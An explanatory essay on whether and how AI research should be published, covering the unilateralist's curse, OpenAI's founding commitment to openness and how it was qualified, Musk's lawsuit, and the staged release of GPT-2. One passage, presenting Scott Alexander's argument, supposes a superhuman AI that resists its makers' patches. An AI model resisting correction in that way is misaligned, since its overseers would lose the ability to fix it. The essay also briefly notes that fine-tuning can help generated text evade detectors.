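The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell no one, and others may have done the same. After war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s, when perhaps only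 four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it to challenge nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it perhaps too early to say whether either decision was a mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a useful paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. A laboratory that lets any cautious employee stop a publication therefore replaces a bias toward publishing with a bias toward withholding.

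### Deferring to the group

Under the proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity," people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Bostrom and colleagues described three ways to do this.

The holders may be able to resolve their disagreement by sharing and discussing their evidence. But they may not know who the other holders are, and explaining to others why the information should be revealed or withheld may reveal it.

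Holders could also correct their own estimates. Those who think publication is worthwhile should ask what it would mean if everyone else disagreed, because their decision matters only in that case; otherwise someone else would publish anyway. In one version of the model, a lone holder should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two holders and to 1, the size of a typical error, with four. Holders can make this correction without communicating, but they need some idea of how many others have the information, and the calculation takes more care than most people can manage.

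The last option is for the holders to act as the group decides while still disagreeing with it. They might follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or publish only if they believe a majority would approve. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

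A vote raises the question of who should vote. If only those able to release the information can vote, the result may favour release, because people who thought the work dangerous may have stopped before they had anything to release. People affected by the decision may also deserve a say, and there could be millions of them. Bostrom and colleagues described these difficulties but did not resolve them.

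*The Unilateralist's Curse* also raises a serious objection to its own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. The paper concedes that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. A reply on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, discusses that concession.

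Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggested that the curse may once have usefully countered excessive deference to authority. Science now rewards originality and being first, so the bias towards acting alone may have less to restrain it. On this reasoning, the principle is much better suited to researchers who gain from publishing quickly than to employees whose contracts and careers already discourage them from speaking.

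### Openness and the race to build AI

People in AI safety disagreed about openness because they feared both careless developers and powerful ones. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI was justified, and asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) answered that question separately for each kind of openness.

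He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short term. Code and algorithms cost little to copy, and sharing them lets more people use them, though the gain would be modest because much was already public. Over a longer period, a general rule of openness might weaken companies' incentive to invest in research, but it would also reduce duplicated work. He expected military uses and surveillance to cause some harm, but thought faster progress would be good overall until AI became extremely advanced.

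His main worry was the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose making a system controllable takes six months of work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but one in a close race may lose its lead to a less careful rival. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. In a close race, a developer is also at a disadvantage if it adopts any safety measure that makes its system slower or less capable.

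Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom reasoned that safety research was already likely to be fairly open, so extra openness would speed it up less than other AI research. He considered this effect weaker than the tightening of the race. He also noted that faster progress looks better to someone who prioritizes people now alive, some of whom will die before the benefits arrive, than to someone who counts future generations equally.

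Openness had benefits too. Developers get less objective feedback about safety than about capability, so safety is easier for them to misjudge, and outside researchers could correct their optimism. A closer race would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Some people hoped that many competing AIs would restrain any one that went wrong, but Bostrom doubted it because developers who shared code might build systems with the same flaw.

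He therefore called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else, and generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about what AI systems could do helped society prepare but might intensify the race. A project might publish code and scientific results while advanced AI was far off, when the information would spread anyway, and stop as the danger approached. But a developer that keeps the option to stop sharing cannot treat its openness now as a firm promise to share advanced AI later.

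### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Bostrom's argument about a race has little bearing on present-day misuse, such as fraud or propaganda. To think about such misuse, many AI researchers borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether that practice suited AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

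One way to judge whether to publish is to compare how much publication would help attackers and defenders. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have found or obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Different parts of a release help different people. A scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that had narrowly missed it. Code matters most to less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train the model.

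Defenders may also already know the information, or may be unable to use it. For publication to help them, enough people must also work on a defence, an effective one must exist, and it must be cheap enough to spread.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and owners had no simple, complete remedy short of giving up master keys. A design for a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, because it helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone protect against one.

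Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to the locks than to the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no one can patch. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Using it on telephone calls could also mean monitoring private conversations and wrongly flagging some of them. Some defenders are companies such as Facebook, whose researchers are among the people most likely to discover the same methods independently.

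Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this reasoning and proposed that an individual researcher ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each researcher could use the others as an excuse, and all of them would publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that carries misuse risks would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from a few examples and did not count actual attacks. The effect of publication also depends on how the AI is used. Defenders can patch software flaws that an AI system helps people find, for instance, so the comparison with computer security may hold better there than for voice fraud. Their main analysis covered only deliberate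 misuse, leaving out the wider benefits of open science and the political effects of spreading a technology. They also warned that less openness could make it harder for outsiders to hold laboratories accountable.

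## Why was OpenAI founded to be open, and how soon did its founders qualify that?

OpenAI's founders shared Bostrom's worry that a small group might keep control of advanced AI, and at first proposed to prevent this by spreading the technology widely. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

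The two men became co-chairs of that nonprofit, which they announced on 11 December. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and promised to share any patents with the world. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Donors had committed $1 billion, and because OpenAI did not have to earn a return, it expected to put the public's interest ahead of its own.

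In an interview that month with Steven Levy, the journalist who had written down the hacker ethic, Altman went further. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and "useable by everyone", not just by Google. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He was more afraid that a single AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, would go wrong or fall into the wrong hands with nothing to counter it.

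### Limits set before the launch

In private, the founders had already agreed that they might withhold some work. Altman's plan of 24 June 2015 included "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and a board of five to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". On 20 November Altman proposed a firmer rule, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk's reply criticised the proposed corporate structure but not this rule.

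The rule may never have taken that form. The table of contents of the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, lists no article on releases, though the bylaws give the board control over all of the corporation's activities. The same filing includes the certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, under which OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate does not define "when applicable".

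The launch statement also said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn (2015) published that day in *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. In the version now on OpenAI's website, the phrase ends with "as possible", without "safely".

### Alexander's objection

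Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in AI safety read, attacked its plan to be open in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagined thinkers in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but that destroys half the planet if the builder makes a mistake, and they send the instructions to every household.

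Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger, because it assumed that somebody could control a superhuman AI. He imagined a race between two other developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and would win any fair race by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair.

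Open publication removes that advantage. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and posts its results online, but holds off on building a superintelligence until it has done the safety work. Dr. Amoral can use those results to build one without waiting, so the most careless person in the world decides when superintelligence gets built.

How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, Alexander granted, many developers will have systems of similar strength and time to adjust them, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. But he expected a hard takeoff, such as an AI that is about as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He pointed out that evolution took millions of years to produce spear-carrying hominids, but their descendants had nuclear weapons only tens of thousands of years later. He also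 suspected that much of the last step to human intelligence came from larger brains rather than new designs, in which case programmers could repeat it by adding computing power. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would achieve little, since there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled.

His other premise was that nobody yet knew how to control such a system. Computers do what programmers tell them, which is often not what the programmers meant. Even after years of work and testing by millions of users, Google Maps occasionally directed people over a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist a patch. Tests on a cow-level AI might also reveal little about a superhuman one, which would have far more options.

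Alexander then asked what openness would gain in return for this risk. He argued that if the technology improved slowly, rivals might overtake a dominant company, as they had overtaken Microsoft, and governments could break up or regulate a monopoly. An AI could help its owner overpower a government only if it advanced too quickly for the government to react, and in that case nobody should be giving the research to people who would misuse it. He preferred constitutional government to Google secretly taking over the world, but thought human extinction would be far worse than either.

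Scott Alexander was quick to dismiss the danger of concentrated power but later took it more seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he weighed the danger of criminals using open models against the possibility that open weights would decide whether people live as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". The race argument also assumes that Dr. Amoral can run what he downloads. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, was telling Musk that computing power limited progress, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. If AGI needs anything near that sum, the most careless person in the world could not afford to take part, though one of a few rich competitors might still be careless.

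### The emails of 2 January 2016

The essay reached OpenAI's leaders sixteen days after Alexander posted it, when Musk received an email linking to it on 2 January 2016. The sender warned him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. The published copy hides the sender's name, but it was reportedly Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders most wanted to catch up with.

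Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever accurately summarised Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He did not dispute it, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

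Musk answered five minutes later: "Yup". OpenAI had existed in public for twenty-two days.

Sutskever had changed the promise from sharing the technology to sharing its benefits, and OpenAI's public statements soon made the same change. In December 2015, OpenAI said it wanted AI itself to be broadly distributed. In a June 2016 post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". A company can distribute the benefits while keeping its model closed, for instance by selling access cheaply or giving away some of its profits.

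The founders shared some of their reservations with the press. In March 2016, a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that doing so was the best approach in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

### The Charter

OpenAI made the qualification formal in April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, when it published its Charter, a statement of its guiding principles. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had recommended a similar division, with openness about safety methods and more caution about the rest.

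The Charter also addressed the race that worried Bostrom and Alexander. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter did not specify what evidence of danger would justify withholding a paper, or who outside the company could check the decision. Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI cited it when withholding the largest version of GPT-2, a program that generated text.

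### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, alleging that they had broken the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of humanity. He also alleged that the partnership with Microsoft had undermined what Rai (2024) described as an original mission of creating open-source technology. In the complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

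OpenAI (2024) cited the January 2016 emails in its defence. It replied that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and it quoted Sutskever's message and Musk's "Yup". The quotation in the main text of the reply stops just before the remark about recruitment. The exchange is good evidence that Musk did not think OpenAI had promised to publish everything forever. It is less relevant to his complaint about profit, because Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was the danger of a hard takeoff.

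Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024, Business Insider reported, and filed another in federal court in August. By the trial in spring 2026, only claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. The case had become less about the word "open" and more about whether Altman and his colleagues had turned a charity into a business after Musk put in $38 million.

No court answered either question. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding on 18 May and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides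 with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026).

### A changed mind or a temporary means?

Some readers of the emails concluded that the founders had never much believed in openness. Big Technology's *After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* called openness "mostly a recruiting tactic". Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, but it could offer researchers the freedom to publish. By Brockman's account, its founding researchers earned $275,000 a year plus some stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million.

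But the founders also gave their public reason in private, when they weren't trying to recruit anyone. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that a "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. In February 2016, weeks after his "Yup", Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". They seem to have sincerely wanted to prevent a monopoly, and to have seen open research as one way to do that for as long as it was safe and useful.

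The argument that OpenAI changed its mind about openness rests mostly on what it told outsiders. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, eight months after Sutskever's email, it described regularly sharing research with the public as "central to the mission" and promised to release software under open-source licences. It also wrote that it had no plans to play any role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI's mission had stayed the same but the way it carried out that mission had evolved.

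The founders changed course on commerce in 2017. They concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars of computing power, and Musk and the others came to favour a for-profit company. That July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit and eventually a government project.

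The evidence suggests that OpenAI's openness about its most powerful AI was conditional from the start. Altman planned to withhold some work six months before the launch, and Sutskever's email spelled out a limit that Musk had already accepted. However, researchers and donors who knew only Altman's interview with Levy had good reason to expect more openness. They also could not have predicted all of OpenAI's reasons for becoming less open. Sutskever had said in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AGI got closer, but when the company withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety.

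## What did the staged release of GPT-2 do, and what did it show?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version. This was the first time it had acted on its Charter's warning about publishing less. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be wrong. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the model in four sizes, while outsiders built their own versions and argued about whether to publish them.

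### What OpenAI feared and what it withheld

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a fictional biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who goes up the mountain and finds them. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on obscure ones, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

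OpenAI worried that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. These dangers were different from the hard takeoff that Sutskever had given in 2016 as the reason to become less open.

In February OpenAI released a paper, code for generating text, and a small model with 124 million parameters, which it first counted as 117 million. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss it. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 retrospective in The Decoder, attributes it to OpenAI.

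For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how laboratories control access to their work, Shevlane interviewed people on several sides of the dispute. A senior member of OpenAI described generating fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus on a laptop in an airport and realising how good the model had become. Staff also wanted to set a precedent, because they expected the field to need more cautious habits within about five years. They were in a hurry because in January Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

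The February announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI first described its plan as a staged release in May.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models and a technical report |
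| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

### Publicity, access and easy copying

The most common reaction in the press and on Twitter was that OpenAI had staged a publicity stunt, according to *The hacker learns to trust*, a LessWrong post. At the time, OpenAI was moving away from its nonprofit structure and raising money, and it had briefed journalists before most scientists knew of the work. Shevlane argued that any laboratory in this position would meet the same suspicion, because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous for doing something new is also claiming credit for the novelty.

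The interviews support a milder version of the charge, that OpenAI wanted attention at least for the question of what researchers should publish. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

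Academics complained, more practically, that they could not study the model. From May OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners, but by August it had named only four research groups, and nearly everyone else had to wait for the public release. Many researchers thought that finding a model's abilities and flaws was their job, and that it took many people trying different things. A doctoral student who made this case to Shevlane also acknowledged that by the time open study shows that a model is dangerous, everyone already has it. A member of OpenAI's policy team said that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government in East Africa, so the company was also consulting disinformation experts.

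Some critics compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had long let people make fake media. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Others thought withholding the model would fail. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. OpenAI had published its method, and the training text came from public web pages. Shevlane estimated the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, too much for most hobbyists but an amount a company or a sponsored student could easily afford.

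### Grover, a generator that detects itself

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute published Grover, a model much like GPT-2 but trained on news articles. It had taken them about two months. A user could give Grover a headline and a web address, and it would write a matching story, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

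The team also adapted Grover to judge whether a person or a machine had written an article. A program that can imitate news has learned the statistical patterns of such text, so a little more training can turn it into a detector. The team took this as an argument for sharing generators. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who could not study these models would have no defense when an adversary built a better one.

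Zellers's team had applied to use GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration of a smaller version and would not let them change how it selected words. They built their own model instead. They then partly followed OpenAI's approach, publishing the training code and smaller generators but giving the largest one only to researchers who emailed. Zellers checked applicants by searching their names on Google. In September the team released the largest model to everyone because other large models were already public.

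OpenAI's detector weakens the argument that defenders need the generator. OpenAI built it by training RoBERTa, a separate language model designed to analyse text, on examples of GPT-2's output. It had been publishing such examples since May, so other researchers could have built detectors in the same way without the large model's weights. They would still have needed the weights to study what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to evade detection. Shevlane also questioned whether websites would pay to run a detector and whether users would accept it.

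### Leahy changes his mind

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google supplied the rest of the computing free through a programme for researchers, and Leahy later valued it at about $43,000.

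Leahy called himself a "curious hacker", and his motives would have been familiar at the 1984 conference. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth" and that putting something off limits makes it more enticing. Bostrom had described this kind of attention hazard eight years earlier.

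Leahy's post drew replies from AI researchers, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy. Most people who responded seemed to favour release. Clark and two of GPT-2's creators spoke to him for about an hour and explained how governments might use the model for disinformation. He found them open and respectful and became more worried about misuse, but he still leaned towards publishing.

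Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris granted that releasing this model would probably do little harm. But he argued that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and the field would then need a habit of letting people take their time over safety without ridicule. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that habit. Six days after his announcement, he said he would keep the model private.

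*The hacker learns to trust* presents this as an escape from the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy could have acted alone but invited objections first. However, the episode is a weak test of that escape, because his copy turned out to be worse than the smallest model OpenAI had released in February. Leahy agreed with a commenter that withholding it was symbolic. Another commenter suspected that a principled refusal was also the most dignified way out of an embarrassing result. Leahy did change his plan, but he kept most of his views about GPT-2 itself.

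### The Brown students publish

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. They emailed its creators for technical help and got no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. They built their model by adapting code from the Grover team, which had published its code but held back its largest model. Each training run used about $50,000 of computing at market prices. They trained ten models, using about $500,000 of computing that Google provided for free, and the first model turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for less than $10,000.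 On standard tests of how well a model predicts text, their model generally scored between OpenAI's two largest.

They said they published the model because withholding it would not keep it from attackers, since many other people could replicate it, and because large language models were the best available tools for detecting generated text. They had also rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training data as an open collection called OpenWebText, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

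Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google was generous because it wanted to show researchers how easily they could train large models on its chips, before its rival Nvidia caught up. Google asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's had attracted too much press. Commercial interest therefore worked against secrecy in this case, although critics more often blame it for secrecy.

The software company Salesforce went further in September and published CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. Several other companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was committed to open-source AI, and the Israeli company AI21 both said they would not release bigger models before OpenAI did, although AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights.

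Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous the model was. In April, one member of its policy team alarmed a colleague by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

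Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge articles written by GPT-2. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had periodically picked which samples to show, as a propagandist would. This made the test realistic, but the results don't show how many bad samples the person discarded. A larger model might save an operator much of that sorting.

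In November OpenAI gave average credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes:

- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The last step added only 0.19, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. OpenAI was considering marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Applying this reasoning at every stage is a problem because each release makes the added risk of the next one look smaller. For example, the full model added 0.84 compared with the version public in May.

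**Detection.** OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without human judgement and other clues, such as information about the account that posted the text. In August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by machines, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model reduced detection accuracy further.

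A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of material: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Detectors often missed individual generated texts, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that they wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

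**Misuse.** OpenAI looked for signs of harmful use of the released models. It found some discussion of spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no sign that anyone was writing code or instructions for misuse. It added that it could not know of every threat and that determined groups could build such models themselves.

### Did the lack of misuse make the delay needless?

The monitoring cannot establish that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 unnecessarily. Until November, OpenAI could monitor public use of only its three smaller models, and the Brown students' copy had been available for less than eleven weeks. Effective machine-written propaganda is also hard to recognise, and OpenAI's own results showed that detectors were unreliable.

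Even a perfect search for misuse would not have shown whether the precautions had prevented it. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, or the delay and the warnings may have discouraged them. Either would have produced much the same record, and nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

Other evidence better supports the critics. GPT-2 often needed several attempts to produce good text, and users had little control over what it wrote. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models became more reliable. By the last stage, withholding the weights could achieve very little because Salesforce had already published a larger model. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the community a full test case. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had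 contributed to the decision to release.

Clark later conceded much of this. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, by then at Anthropic, as saying that someone can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong. He also said that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is a big problem. By 2024, training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $20.

That hindsight does not settle whether the decision was reasonable in February 2019, when neither OpenAI nor its critics had measured the risk. Waiting nine months to find out did fairly little harm, but academics lost time, students used a great deal of donated computing to duplicate a model that already existed, and a warning about a model that proved fairly harmless made later warnings easier to dismiss.

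### Publication norms after GPT-2

OpenAI mainly wanted to change how the field decides what to publish. In March 2019 it held a dinner on the subject with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups interested in AI. The guests disagreed about whether corporate laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publication. But a leader of one large laboratory, who had recently designed its review process, left keen to consider adding such a check. By August OpenAI and the Partnership were working on questions that researchers might ask themselves before publishing, and this work grew into a project called Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning.

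Large companies had already begun to withhold some models. Facebook withheld a poker program in 2019, reportedly because players could use it to cheat online. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot while it studied safety and bias, and Microsoft did not release a 17-billion-parameter language model. Shevlane thought companies found withholding easier than universities did because they review papers internally and can order employees not to publish. This power worried people later that year, when Google asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many observers suspected that the company wanted to suppress criticism.

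*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a company would end their access for reporting unflattering results.

OpenAI used a staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and learned from outsiders that CLIP could steer other programs to generate pictures, a use OpenAI had given little thought. But a staged release works only while the developer keeps control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

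The Decoder concluded that staged release never caught on. Most developers instead tested a model, added safeguards and then launched it. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI sold access through a hosted service. Anthropic revived withholding in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, this time after the model had found thousands of serious software flaws.

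## Should alignment and interpretability research be published?

Bostrom had welcomed openness about safety methods as long as it did not reveal too much else. Alignment researchers disagreed about how often their work meets that condition. A developer has to understand and control a model both to make it safe and to make it useful enough to sell, so a discovery that helps with safety may also help make the model more useful.

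MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) compared alignment insights to two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. An alignment insight might likewise only make AI more reliable, or it might help researchers build more capable AI, and they might not know which for years.

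### MIRI's closed research

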